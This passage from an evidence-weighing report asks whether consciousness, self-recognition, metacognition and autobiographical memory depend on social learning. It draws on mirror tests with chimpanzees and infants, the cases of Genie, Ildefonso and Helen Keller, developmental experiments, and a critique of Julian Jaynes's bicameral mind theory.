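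Newborns are a better test because society has had little time to affect them. Within a day of birth they distinguish their own cry from other babies' cries, and within three days they distinguish their mother's voice from a stranger's. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* lists these findings but says it is still unknown whether newborns are aware. *Scientific American* similarly says that newborns fixate on faces and grimace in pain, but that these responses could be automatic.

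*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, a 2025 paper, notes that connections between the thalamus and the cortex form around the 25th week of pregnancy, and that many researchers consider them essential for processing sensory input. The large brain networks associated with consciousness in adults are also present in late-term fetuses, though immature. So some of the necessary brain structures develop before anyone can talk to the child face to face, but this doesn't tell us whether they are already producing experience. The youngest infants provide the fairest test of the social theory, but it is also hardest to tell whether they are conscious.

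Most specialists nevertheless think that newborns are conscious. In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 75% of respondents said that they typically are and 9% said that they aren't. Asked when consciousness begins, 44% chose late pregnancy and only 6% chose the period after six months of age. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers use these figures to criticise the review for implying that very early and very late dates were about equally respectable in the field. For self-consciousness, by contrast, 49% chose the period after six months. The respondents were conference-goers who volunteered, and the survey didn't define "self-consciousness" and recorded opinions rather than observations of babies. Still, many people who study the subject evidently believe that experience begins well before the ability to think about oneself.

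### Chimpanzees raised alone

Experimenters have kept some animals in far greater social isolation than any human infant experiences. The best-known results come from the mirror test, which the American psychologist Gordon Gallup devised to find out whether animals recognise themselves.

In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, Gallup (1977) describes putting young wild-born chimpanzees in separate cages, each with a full-length mirror, for ten days. At first they bobbed and made threats, as they would to a stranger. After two or three days they were using the mirror to pick food from their teeth. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear, where they couldn't see it directly. They couldn't smell or feel the dye. After they woke, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it. They touched them more than 25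 times as often with the mirror. Other chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the dye.

In 1971 Gallup and colleagues compared wild-born chimpanzees, which lived in groups, with chimpanzees born in the laboratory and raised in isolation. After nine days with a mirror, the wild-born animals touched the marks placed on them 13.5 times as often as the isolated ones, which never used the mirror to inspect themselves. Three more chimpanzees raised in isolation also showed no sign of self-recognition. After the experimenters housed two of these three together for three months, both showed preliminary signs of recognising themselves, but the third, which had stayed alone, did not.

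Gallup saw this as support for Mead's view that individuals need to see themselves from another's point of view, but he also gave other explanations. A chimpanzee that had never met another might not find it odd that the animal in the mirror only copied it. Isolation might also have damaged the animals' ability to learn, or made them too upset by new situations to show what they had learned.

The samples were also very small. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, a critique of the mirror test, counts four chimpanzees that passed in the 1971 experiment, and the follow-up compared two animals with one. Heyes objects that Gallup reported group totals, which hide how individuals behaved. The session without the mirror also always came first, so the animals may have touched their faces more in the second session because the anaesthetic was wearing off. In a later study of 30 chimpanzees,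 the average number of touches rose only from 2.5 without the mirror to 3.9 with it. If isolation affects how quickly chimpanzees recover from the anaesthetic, or how often they touch their faces in general, the difference between Gallup's groups might have little to do with self-recognition.

Even taken at face value, the results don't bear directly on phenomenal consciousness. Gallup distinguishes having an experience from being aware of having it, and he designed the test to detect that awareness. The isolated chimpanzees looked at the mirror intently for the whole period, while the wild-born ones gradually lost interest. This is no evidence that the isolated chimpanzees lacked experience, though it doesn't prove they had any. Heyes doubts that passing the test even shows a concept of self. Human children start to pass when they are nearly two, with differences between cultures, but one-year-olds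 who fail still cry when they fall over.

Gallup also mentions Vicki, a chimpanzee that grew up in a human home and learned to sort photographs into humans and animals. She put her own picture with the humans. She may have thought she was human, or just noticed the resemblance. If she did think so, growing up with humans influenced what she took herself to be, though she would have had a self-concept either way.

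### Genie, Ildefonso and Helen Keller

In 1970 California authorities discovered a thirteen-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her in a bedroom for most of her life. He tied her to a child's toilet seat during the day and beat her when she made noise. Hardly anyone spoke to her, and she had almost no language. She later learned many words and joined them into short phrases, but she never mastered English grammar.

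Genie had been beaten and badly undernourished, and researchers disagreed about whether she had also had an intellectual disability from birth, so we can't tell which of her difficulties came from a lack of conversation. She also hadn't grown up without other people, since her father's abuse was a form of social contact. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for years, recorded that Genie, once she had some words, described her father hitting her with a piece of wood and making her cry. She may have been reconstructing what must have happened, but if she remembered it, she had felt pain and formed a memory of it before she had the language to describe either.

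We can learn little from her case about what language contributes, because she was deprived of so much else. Deaf adults who have never learned a language are more informative, and they are not rare among poor deaf people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Man Without Words* (1995), a review of Susan Schaller's memoir. At a school for the deaf in Los Angeles, Schaller, an American Sign Language interpreter, met a 27-year-old man whom she calls Ildefonso. According to Publishers Weekly's *A Man Without Words*, he had no language at all. She first tried to teach him the sign for "cat". He took a long time to realise that the sign was a name, and he wept when he did.

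In *Teaching the Unteachable*, The Trumpet's retelling of the story, Schaller visits Ildefonso five years later, when he is fluent in sign language, and asks what his life used to be like. The question upsets him. He says that he can no longer think in his old way and can't remember what his thoughts were. His answer implies that he had an earlier way of thinking and lost access to it, not that his mind had been empty. People can have experiences that they later forget or can't put into words.

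Almost everything known about Ildefonso comes from Schaller, a sympathetic teacher who wasn't running an experiment. *From Languageless Interaction to Enlanguaged Interaction* (Mackenzie, 1999), a philosophy thesis about him, also uses her book as its main source. Ildefonso had lived and worked among other people, so he was not unsocialised. Schaller describes meeting friends of his who had no sign language but acted out stories for one another in mime. If she understood them correctly, people can tell stories about their lives without a language.

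Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months, and was six when Anne Sullivan came to teach her to spell words with her fingers. As an adult, Keller wrote that before Sullivan came "I did not know that I am", and that consciousness first existed for her when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me". Her account seems to be the most direct testimony in support of the social theory.

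However, the details of her account suggest otherwise. Keller says that she felt anger, satisfaction and desire, and that the wetness of rain was uncomfortable enough to make her run and shut the window. When she wanted ice cream, she could taste it on her tongue and feel the handle of the freezer turning in her hand. She also made a sign for it, which her mother understood. She is describing experiences, but she says she could not compare one state of mind with another, look ahead, or know that she was the one who felt and wanted things. In the terms used here, she was phenomenally conscious but not yet self-conscious.

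Her testimony has its own weaknesses. She wrote it some twenty years later, after reading a good deal of philosophy, and warned that she couldn't hope to describe that period adequately. She also hadn't lived without society. She had heard people speak for a year and a half before her illness, and afterwards she lived with a family who looked after her, and folded the laundry and fed the turkeys as they did. What she learned later might also have shaped her memories of anger and ice cream. But anyone who dismisses those memories for that reason can't rely on her statement that she wasn't conscious, because it comes from the same recollections.

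### Why there is no decisive experiment

An experiment to test this would have to give a child everything she needs except socialisation. The thirteenth-century friar Salimbene, who was hostile to the Emperor Frederick II, claimed that Frederick had tried something like it. Salimbene wrote that Frederick ordered nurses to feed and bathe a group of babies without talking to them, to find out what language they would speak, and that all the babies died.

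Whether or not the story is true, nobody could ethically repeat the experiment, and doing so wouldn't answer the question. Babies who are fed and kept warm but not held, looked at or comforted when they cry can suffer serious harm. If a child raised this way developed badly, researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a lack of socialisation or injury from neglect.

The experimenters might try having a machine care for the baby. But a machine that comforted her whenever she seemed distressed would be responding to her apparent feelings, much as a parent does, and Prinz could fairly say that it had begun to socialise her. The less responsive they made the machine, the more the experiment would become a study of neglect. At the end, the child also wouldn't be able to tell them what she felt, so they would have to infer it from her cries and brain activity. A defender of the social theory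 could accept all those measurements and still deny that she had ever felt anything.

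## Which parts of self-knowledge do children learn from others?

Psychologists can compare children whose parents raise them very differently, and they can teach a skill to some children and not others. These methods are better for studying self-consciousness and the narrative self than phenomenal consciousness, because a toddler can show or say what she knows about herself.

### A mirror and a shopping trolley

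By the age of two, most Western toddlers pass the mirror test by touching a mark on their own face when they see it in the mirror. Many psychologists assumed that culture made little difference. In 1986 Priel and de Schonen reported that Bedouin infants who had never used mirrors passed at the same age as Israeli infants who had.

Later comparisons found large differences. Cebioglu (2019) tested infants aged 18 to 22 months, and 68% passed in urban Canada, compared with 7% in rural Vanuatu, an island country in the South Pacific. In 2012, Joscha Kärtner and colleagues found that infants aged 16 to 21 months passed more often in German and Indian cities than in rural parts of India and Cameroon. Tanya Broesch and colleagues tested children as old as six, and in some non-Western places almost none touched the mark.

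A five-year-old who answers to her name and knows which things are hers probably has a concept of herself, even if she doesn't touch the mark. Broesch and colleagues suggested that children whose parents value obedience may have left the mark alone because they assumed the experimenter had put it there on purpose.

Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural differences in self-recognition*, doubt that unfamiliarity with mirrors explains much of why younger children fail the test. More than 90% of the infants they studied in Scotland and Turkey played with mirrors regularly, compared with only 15% in Zambia. But infants who take the test repeatedly don't pass it any earlier, even in groups that start with very little experience of mirrors. Cebioglu also concluded that the low pass rate in Vanuatu wasn't due to infants having no interest in touching marks or not understanding how a reflection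 corresponds to the world.

A newer study, *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers* (Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026), suggests that toddlers in Vanuatu do pass the mirror test, but later than Canadian toddlers. It tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months. Only 29% passed, the youngest at 24 months, but most children passed by the end of their third year. Those who passed were also more likely to look embarrassed or groom themselves. If the others had recognised themselves but not cared about the mark, they should have been just as embarrassed. So the low scores before the age of two probably reflect a real difference in when children recognise themselves, while obedience may explain more of the failures among older children.

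But the mirror test measures only one kind of self-knowledge. Ross and colleagues suspected that it favours children whose parents treat them as separate individuals, so they gave the same infants a second test. The experimenter stood the infant on a mat attached to a toy shopping trolley and encouraged her to push it to her mother. The trolley would not move until the infant stepped off the mat, so she had to realise that her body was the obstacle.

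The 86 infants were 15 to 18 months old. The Scottish infants recognised themselves in the mirror more often than the Zambian infants, but the Zambian infants did better on the trolley test. The Turkish infants did about as well as the Scottish infants on the mirror test and about as well as the Zambian infants on the trolley test. Success on one test was unrelated to success on the other, overall or within any group. An infant who seems slow to develop a self-concept by one measure may therefore be quick by another.

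The trolley result calls for some caution. None of the Zambian infants had seen a toy trolley before, and nine of the 33 refused to go near it, so the rest may have been the bolder ones. The Zambian families were also the only ones observed by a foreign researcher.

It is even less clear which part of an infant's upbringing matters. Ross and colleagues filmed each mother and infant playing with stacking cups and analysed 90 seconds of footage. The Scottish mothers used about 32 phrases, roughly a quarter of which told the infant what to do. The Zambian mothers used about eight, nearly all of them instructions. Infants whose mothers talked more did better on the mirror test and worse on the trolley test. But once Ross and colleagues took account of where the families lived, no single feature of the mothers' behaviour predicted success on either test. Location explained only about 14% of the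 variation on the mirror test and 16% on the trolley test.

Other researchers have found better candidates. *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* reports that children recognise themselves earlier in cultures where parents spend a lot of time face to face with babies, as in Greece, than in cultures where parents rely more on body contact, as in Cameroon. Costa Rica fell in between. Cebioglu found that the best predictor of self-recognition was how much a mother imitated her infant during play. This was also true in a second sample, all from urban Canada, even after Cebioglu allowed for differences in the infants' temperament.

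This is what we would expect if, as Prinz argues, babies see their own actions reflected in the behaviour of adults. But these are correlations, and they could also arise because toddlers who are already more self-aware are more fun to imitate.

An experiment on touch suggests a route to self-recognition that depends less on other people. The researchers gave infants practice at reaching for spots on their own bodies where they felt a touch. Neuroscience News' *Touch and See* reports that these infants recognised themselves in the mirror earlier than two comparison groups without such practice. The researchers concluded that touching themselves teaches babies to find places on their bodies, including places they can see only in a mirror. Robards-Forbes (2024), in *First recognition of self in the mirror is spurred by touch*, quotes one of the researchers, Jeffrey Lockman, as saying that babies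 who pull on their toes "are not just playing". An adult arranged the practice, but babies could also learn to reach the place where they feel something while alone in a cot.

### Learning to judge one's own mind

A child also has to learn things about herself that she can't see in a mirror, such as whether she really knows where she left her shoes. This takes explicit metacognition, which is conscious and usually reportable judgement of one's own mental states, as opposed to the automatic monitoring that goes on all the time. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly corrected some of skilled typists' mistakes on the screen and inserted others. The typists slowed down after their real mistakes but not after the inserted ones, so their automatic monitoring was right. Yet many of them made the wrong conscious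 judgement, taking the blame for the inserted mistakes and not noticing the ones the researchers had corrected.

In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) accept that babies may inherit a capacity for automatic monitoring, but argue that people acquire explicit monitoring largely through cultural learning. In this kind of learning, what the learner acquires resembles, and depends on, what another person already knows. They argue that other people help us tell inner signals apart, interpret them and communicate them.

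Inner signals are easy to confuse. A walker who sees a dark shape among the trees could mistake uncertainty about whether it is a bear for fear of a bear, or the reverse. People do mix up such feelings to some extent. When experimenters briefly flashed a disgusted face, people's confidence in an unrelated visual judgement changed slightly. Heyes and colleagues suggest that adults help children tell feelings apart by giving them different names. In peek-a-boo, a baby is alternately certain and uncertain that there is a face in front of her, and she hears different words each time. Because the face surprises her both when it appears and when it disappears, she can also learn that surprise is different from uncertainty. This is plausible, but Heyes and colleagues say that which games help is still an open question.

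Children also need to learn what a signal means. People generally take the ease of reading or recognising something as a sign that it is true or familiar, which can mislead them. In one experiment on eyewitness memory, people were more confident but less accurate about faces that the experimenters had lit brightly. Experience can reverse the habit. When experimenters made false statements easy to read and true ones hard to read, participants started to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Schoolchildren get a similar lesson when teachers warn them to reread any multiple-choice question that seems too easy.

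To communicate confidence, people have to agree on what their words mean. If a climber says she is "sure" the rope will hold and means a 75% chance, it is dangerous for her partner to think she means 95%. Experiments in which groups judge hard-to-see images together have found that people quickly develop a common language for confidence, and that groups with better coordination make more accurate decisions. Heyes and colleagues admit that this is the least surprising part of their theory, since few people doubt that we learn such conventions from others. But it affects how we should interpret other research. When a survey finds that people in finance are unusually confident, for example, they may just have learned to talk that way.

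The best evidence for cultural learning comes from training. School programmes that taught pupils to set goals and question themselves improved their learning and their awareness of how well they were doing. In another study, adults received feedback on their confidence in a visual task. Afterwards their confidence matched their accuracy better in both that task and a memory task, so they had learned something more general than how to answer one kind of question.

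Such experiments are evidence that other people shape explicit metacognition, but not that they make it possible. Whether all of the experiments show cultural learning is also debatable. Heyes and colleagues count the one with easy and difficult statements as cultural learning because the experimenters designed the pattern and passed it on, but people could presumably learn from a similar pattern that nobody had designed.

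Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. But someone can be more confident in general without being any better at telling when she is right. This ability, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, matters most for the theory. A person who has it is surer of her correct answers than of her mistakes. Heyes and colleagues knew of no study that compared metacognitive sensitivity across cultures.

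Heyes and colleagues also consider a bolder claim, that cultural selection has shaped metacognition. Suppose some families teach children a better way to check their doubts. If more people copied those families, the method would spread over the generations, even if nobody understood why it worked. The claim could be false even if every child learned metacognition from her parents, because useless methods might spread just as easily. They say there is less evidence for cultural selection than for cultural learning, partly because nobody has seriously investigated it. They propose testing whether people with high sensitivity pass more of it on to those they work with.

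### Admitting ignorance to someone who needs help

Older experiments suggested that children are poor at explicit metacognition until they are about six. If an adult shows a preschooler three toys and then hides one without letting the child see which, the child will often claim to know which one it is. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, suspected that this was partly because the adult asking the question had hidden the toy and obviously knew the answer, so the children had no practical reason to admit that they didn't.

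In four studies with a total of 195 German children, Meyer and colleagues tried to give them a reason. An experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a box and left. A second adult, who could win a sticker by naming the animal, then asked the child for help. The child sat at a clear window in the box on some trials and at a blurry one on others.

The first study tested 66 children aged three and five and counted any sign of doubt, including attempts to peek. Children of both ages often expressed doubt at the blurry window and rarely at the clear one. The second study tested 64 other children and counted only an explicit no to the partner's question "Do you know which animal it is?" as admitting ignorance. Three-year-olds said no on 81% of trials at the blurry window and 2% at the clear one. Five-year-olds said no on only 61% of trials at the blurry window, which is odd if the ability simply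 improves with age.

The blurry window might have reminded the children that they couldn't see. In the third study, 32 three-year-olds sat at a solid side of the box instead. They admitted ignorance on 63% of trials, which was not significantly lower than before.

The fourth study had no partner, so the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question. The 33 three-year-olds admitted that they didn't know on 45% of trials. That is lower than the 63% in the matching study with a partner, as a social theory would predict, but the effect of not being able to see did not differ significantly between the two studies (p = 0.11). The 45% is also well above the 22% and 30% in two earlier experiments without a partner.

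Meyer and colleagues had only about thirty children in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of the partner. But something else about their method evidently helped the children. The box may have made the contrast between knowing and not knowing unusually clear, and the warm-up game with the partner taught the children that it was all right not to know. The studies are good evidence that three-year-olds can judge and report their own ignorance, but much weaker evidence that they do it because another person needs the information.

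Even a clear effect of the partner would not have shown that children learn the ability from other people, because people can use an ability socially without having learned it from others. Frith argues that explicit metacognition serves mainly, and perhaps only, to help people deal with one another, by letting them share information and explain what they have done. That would not show that they learn it from others. Newborns don't have to be taught to cry, even though crying works because somebody hears it. Conversely, hardly anyone learns to read alone, even though people can read in private.

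Frith suggests that explicit metacognition evolved because it helped people make better decisions together. If so, children might inherit much of this ability, even if they use it most readily when a partner needs help. Following children whose parents differ in how often they ask questions like "Are you sure?" would give better evidence on whether children learn metacognition from others. Heyes and colleagues predict that such talk will speed up its development. They note that children's understanding of other people's minds varies with how much their mothers talk about thoughts and feelings.

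### Learning to remember a life

Parents also talk to children about what they did yesterday. In Cebioglu's research, Canadian mothers playing with toddlers mentioned past events more often than mothers in Vanuatu. Cultures also differ in how autobiographical memory and the narrative self emerge by the age of four, according to *Early socio-cognitive development*, a University of Münster page about Kärtner's research.

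The psychologists Katherine Nelson and Robyn Fivush argue that conversations with parents about past events teach children how to remember their own lives. Suppose two boys have been to the zoo. One mother asks what they saw and, when her son doesn't answer, asks again. The other says they saw an elephant, it sprayed water everywhere and he laughed, then asks what it did next. Psychologists call the second style elaborative. A boy who often has such conversations practices putting events in order, saying how he felt about them and treating them as part of his own past.

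Studies that follow families over several years have found that children whose mothers reminisce elaborately go on to say more about the past. This could be partly because some families are more talkative, or because a child's good memory encourages his mother to add detail. To address this problem, Elaine Reese and Rhiannon Newcombe, in a 2007 study, recruited 115 mothers of toddlers and taught about half of them to reminisce elaborately. Two years after the study began, the trained mothers were still reminiscing more elaborately than the others, and their children contributed richer memories to the conversations. When a researcher asked the questions instead, the trained mothers' children were more accurate than the other children only if they had shown greater self-awareness at the start. So conversation seems to build on an idea of oneself that a child already has.

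Early conversations may also affect how far back people remember. In 2009 Fiona Jack and colleagues, including Reese, interviewed 17 adolescents whose mothers had been recorded reminiscing with them before they were four. Those whose mothers had been more elaborative reported earlier first memories. The age of first memories also differs between cultures. In 2001 Qi Wang found that American students' first memories dated from almost six months earlier in life than those of Chinese students. In New Zealand, Shelley MacDonald and colleagues found that Māori adults reported earlier first memories than adults of European or Asian descent, and suggested that this might be because the past is important in Māori culture.

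Any one of these dates is hard to trust, because people often can't say how old they were. Someone may also remember a story her parents kept telling and mistake it for a memory of the event. The training study is stronger evidence, but it concerns how much children recall and how they tell it, so it doesn't show that a child without such conversations would remember nothing of her past. Helen Keller's memory of wanting ice cream, if it was accurate, suggests that a child can remember an episode without talking about it with anyone. More plausibly, children learn from these conversations how to join episodes into an account of who they are.

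### Independent and interdependent selves

How children describe themselves may depend on where they grow up. In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama contrasted an independent view of the self, which they associated with the West, with an interdependent view, which is more common in East Asia and elsewhere. People with an independent view see themselves as separate individuals with their own qualities, so a woman might say that she is curious and stubborn. People with an interdependent view see themselves in relation to others, so a woman might say that she is a daughter and a member of a choir.

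The contrast between independence and interdependence has been very influential but is often too simple. The Turkish psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı objected that it treats autonomy and closeness to others as opposites, when a family may value both. Ross and colleagues' results from infants in Istanbul fit this objection well. If independence and interdependence were two ends of one scale, we might expect Turkish infants to score in the middle on both tests. They did about as well as the better group on each test, although there were only 22 of them.

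Larger surveys of adults have raised the same doubt. In 2016 Vivian Vignoles and colleagues published a survey of more than 7,000 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They needed seven dimensions to describe how people saw themselves, including how far they relied on themselves and how much they wanted to be different from others. Some of Markus and Kitayama's predictions held up, but people in most places were independent in some ways and interdependent in others. Kuba Krys and colleagues reported in 2022 that Latin American societies value the group at least as much as East Asian ones do, but that Latin Americans describe themselves as independent in most respects at least as strongly as Westerners do.

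Questionnaires record how people describe themselves, which may differ from how they think or act when nobody is asking. People also have to know whom "I" refers to before they can judge how well a statement using "I" describes them. These surveys are therefore evidence about the narrative self and the kind of person people hope to be, both of which clearly vary with culture, but they don't show how people first become able to think of themselves as themselves.

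## Did people once live without a conscious self?

Children today grow up among adults who already have a sense of self. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), the American psychologist Julian Jaynes argued that the first such adults lived only about 3,000 years ago. On his account, the people who built the earliest cities could talk, farm and keep records, but had no inner life like ours. When habit was not enough to guide them, they heard a voice telling them what to do and obeyed it. Jaynes thought that one half of the brain produced the voices and the other carried out their commands. He thought people became conscious when their societies collapsed and the voices stopped.

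If he was right, people with brains like ours once lived without a unified self, and later generations learned to have one. But the theory combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### An inner space built from metaphors

Jaynes thought that people could perceive, learn and even reason without consciousness. *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, a lecture published in 1986, describes Karl Marbe's 1901 experiment, in which trained observers judged which of two identical-looking weights was heavier. They were aware of the task and the weights, but could find no conscious experience of making the judgement. Jaynes inferred that people who lacked consciousness could still have solved problems.

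Such people would have been unable to remember their last swim the way most of us tend to, by picturing ourselves in the water from above or from the side, a view we never had. Jaynes calls the imagined space in which this happens "mind-space", and the "I" that seems to look around in it the "analog I". This "I" also fits events into a story with a before and an after. In this report's terms, Jaynes was mostly describing self-consciousness and the narrative self.

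It is less clear whether Jaynes also meant phenomenal consciousness. He argued that anyone who considers consciousness necessary for perception must grant it to white blood cells, since they detect bacteria. But seeing red could be an experience even if a blood cell's reaction to a bacterium isn't. In *What Is Dennett’s Theory a Theory of?*, Block reports a story from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked Jaynes what it was like to be a person before consciousness. Jaynes replied that it was no different from being a table or a chair. The story is second-hand, but if Jaynes meant it seriously, he was denying that these people felt pain.

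Jaynes thought that metaphors created mind-space. Someone who has just solved a problem needs a way to express what happened, and says "I see it". Seeing requires a space and somebody looking, so the metaphor suggests both. In his view, people who keep talking this way begin to find a space inside themselves, where ideas can lie at the back of the mind and an "I" can approach them.

Jaynes's evidence is that the words we use for mental events come from the physical world. This is good evidence about the words' origin, but it doesn't show that self-consciousness began with them. Physicists borrowed the word "current" from water, but electric currents existed before they had a name. Jaynes would reply that metaphors change how people imagine their own minds, whereas a wire is unaffected by what we call it. That is plausible, but it would only show that language influences self-consciousness,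 and Jaynes has to show that language created it.

Cases of people who grew up without language give mixed support to Jaynes's theory. Helen Keller said she didn't know that she existed until she had words, which fits the theory well, but she also remembered imagining ice cream before then. Ildefonso's friends, who mimed stories to one another, seem to have narrated without language. The best support for the theory comes from research on mothers who reminisce with their children, but that research doesn't address Jaynes's claims about gods or ancient Greece.

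### The voice that Achilles heard

Jaynes called the earlier mind "bicameral", after legislatures with two chambers, because one part of it made decisions and the other carried them out. He thought hallucinated voices helped govern the first towns, since people could hear their chief's orders when he wasn't there. In Mesopotamia, people brought questions to statues of gods and, according to Jaynes, heard the statues answer. In his account, they had no mind-space in which to question an order, so they had to obey.

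Jaynes cites research suggesting that about half the general population has at some time heard a voice when nobody had spoken. At least a third of children between two and five have an imaginary playmate, and he believed that they often really hear it. This suggests that healthy people can hallucinate voices, but not that everyone once did, or that nobody could disobey the voices.

His main evidence for this obedience is the *Iliad*. He finds nobody reflecting or weighing a decision in what he takes to be its oldest parts. When a hero faces an important choice, a god speaks and the hero obeys. In one of Jaynes's examples, from Book 1, King Agamemnon threatens to take a captive woman, Briseis, from the warrior Achilles. Achilles is drawing his sword when the goddess Athene, whom nobody else can see, seizes him by the hair and tells him to stop. Jaynes thinks that the stress of the decision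 made men like Achilles hallucinate, though a modern reader may take Athene as a poetic way of describing self-control.

The lines around Athene's speech don't fit this reading well. In A. T. Murray's translation of Homer's *Iliad* (1924), Achilles' heart "was divided" before she arrived, and he was pondering whether to kill Agamemnon or curb his anger. Athene tells him that she has come to stop him "if you will obey", a condition that would make little sense if he couldn't refuse. Achilles then says he should obey because the gods listen to those who do. Yet the Julian Jaynes Society states in *Julian Jaynes's Theory* that he "never stops to deliberate".

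Jaynes had two replies to passages like this. He argued that translators read modern psychology into words such as *phrenes*, which originally referred to something physical. (Murray translates the phrase containing *phrenes* as "mind and heart".) But Achilles is choosing between two courses of action even if the word refers to an organ. Jaynes also held that later poets had added to the *Iliad*. They probably did, but scholars would need to date the additions on other grounds, such as grammar. Otherwise, anyone could protect the theory by calling every thoughtful passage late.

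*Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?* (1977), Block's review of Jaynes's book, adds examples of deceit. In the *Iliad*, Patroclus wears Achilles' armour to frighten the Trojans, and the Greeks kill a Trojan spy after falsely promising him safety. Block also asks whose voice it would have been if a hallucination had told Odysseus to build the Trojan horse, and argues that Odysseus would still have planned the trick, "albeit in a rather odd way". This is a good point about planning, but Jaynes claimed that bicameral people didn't experience their solutions as their own, not that they couldn't solve problems.

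A 2022 conference paper listed in the digital library Omnika found much less mental language in the *Iliad* than in the *Odyssey*. Jaynes would expect this if the *Odyssey* comes from a later stage in the development of consciousness. But the *Iliad* is about a war, and the *Odyssey* is about a man who gets home by lying about who he is, so the *Odyssey* needs more words for thoughts, whatever the poets' own minds were like.

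### Older texts and societies without writing

Jaynes dated the change to between 1400 and 600 BC. In his account, overpopulation, migration and natural disasters had disrupted the old kingdoms, and written orders had less power than spoken ones because people could look away from them. He quoted a Babylonian poem whose speaker complains, "My god has forsaken me and disappeared", and argued that people turned to divination because their gods had stopped speaking to them. Many kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean did collapse around 1200 BC.

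But the changes Jaynes attributed to it are older. He thought that literature first described gods abandoning people in this period, yet the Sumerian *Lament for Ur*, from around 2000 BC, opens with one god after another leaving their temples. Diviners in Mesopotamia were reading sheep's livers by about 1800 BC. The laws of Hammurabi, from around 1750 BC, let a man who had injured someone in a fight swear that he hadn't done it knowingly, and then pay only for the doctor. It is hard to see what this oath could have meant to people who never thought about their own intentions.

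In an Egyptian text from about 1900 BC, a man who wants to die argues with his own soul. Jaynes could call the soul a hallucinated voice, but the man talks back to it. He could also point out that he dated an earlier breakdown in Egypt to before this text, but then either consciousness began there centuries before 1400 BC, or a breakdown can happen without producing it. Jaynes warned that hieroglyphs and cuneiform are very hard to translate when they concern psychology, which is a fair reason to be cautious about all these texts, including the Babylonian poem he relies on.

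Jaynes also compared two books of the Bible. Amos, from about 800 BC, reports the voice of God, while Ecclesiastes, from about 200 BC, is a meditation on time and wisdom. He attributed them to two different mentalities, but a prophecy and a philosophical essay would differ in much the same way even if one person had written both.

Societies without writing are an even bigger problem for Jaynes. According to Block's review, Jaynes thought the Incas weren't conscious until the Spanish conquered them in the sixteenth century, and his main evidence was how easily they lost. But the Incas had just been through an epidemic and a civil war, and had never faced horses or steel swords. After the Spanish captured the emperor Atahualpa, he offered to fill a room with gold in exchange for his life.

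Aboriginal Australians had no cities or writing, and their ancestors reached Australia tens of thousands of years before Jaynes's date. In Sydney in about 1791, three years after the first British colonists arrived, a young woman named Patyegarang told the officer William Dawes that her people were angry because white men had settled there, and afraid because of the guns. She was explaining her people's behaviour by their feelings, and giving reasons for those feelings. A defender of Jaynes could say that Aboriginal Australians had invented consciousness independently, but if they did so without overcrowded cities, collapsing kingdoms or writing, then consciousness doesn't require any of these.

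Jaynes considered a weaker version of his theory, in which consciousness began soon after language and existed alongside the voices until about 1000 BC. He admitted that this version would more easily explain highly developed cultures such as Sumer, but rejected it because it was almost impossible to disprove.

### Do voices come from the right hemisphere?

In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. Jaynes suggested that in bicameral people the matching areas of the right hemisphere stored advice and commands, and sent them to the left as hallucinated speech. His 1976 book drew on experiments from the 1960s on split-brain patients. Those experiments make it easier to imagine one hemisphere directing the other, but they don't show that hallucinated voices pass from the right hemisphere to the left.

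We can't scan the brains of ancient Mesopotamians, so the nearest test is to scan people who hear voices now. About 70% of people with schizophrenia do, according to *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia*. In *Functional MRI Evaluation of Multiple Neural Networks Underlying Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*, 15 volunteers with schizophrenia or a related disorder pressed buttons in a scanner when the voices started and stopped. While they heard voices, activity increased in frontal and temporal regions on both sides of the brain.

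In other studies, one side of the brain was more active than the other. *Auditory Hallucinations as Translational Psychiatry* describes how Kompus and colleagues combined earlier scans and found that the activity centred on the left temporal lobe, in areas used to understand speech. The review *Interhemispheric auditory connectivity* mentions one study that gives Jaynes some support, in which the activity was somewhat stronger on the right. In another, patients who heard voices responded to real speech more on the right than on the left, the reverse of the usual pattern, and the researchers suggested that communication between the patients' hemispheres might have changed.

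Researchers disagree about whether hallucinating a voice resembles hearing a real one. *Auditory hallucinations activate language and verbal short-term memory* found no increase in auditory cortex activity when patients hallucinated voices, although real speech did increase it.

The scans suggest that hearing voices involves both hemispheres, which we wouldn't expect if the right one were simply speaking to the left. They don't quite refute Jaynes, because a scan shows which areas are active during a hallucination, not where the words originated. Modern patients may also differ from healthy people in a society that expected everyone to hear gods. But if they do, Jaynes can't use modern patients as evidence for his model.

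### Is consciousness more like gravity or money?

Block objects that even if Jaynes were right about all the ancient texts, he would have shown only that people began to *think* of themselves as conscious. People who believed that gods directed their actions might have made decisions just as we do but explained them differently. They could have been conscious before anyone had the concept of consciousness, just as objects fell before Newton had a theory of gravity.

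In *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology*, Dennett replies that some things can't exist before their concepts. Metal discs could have existed before anyone had the concept of money, but they wouldn't have been money, and people who ran around a field with no idea of baseball wouldn't have been playing it. Dennett thinks right and wrong are like this too, since a lion that kills a wildebeest does nothing wrong. He takes Jaynes to be making the same kind of claim about consciousness.

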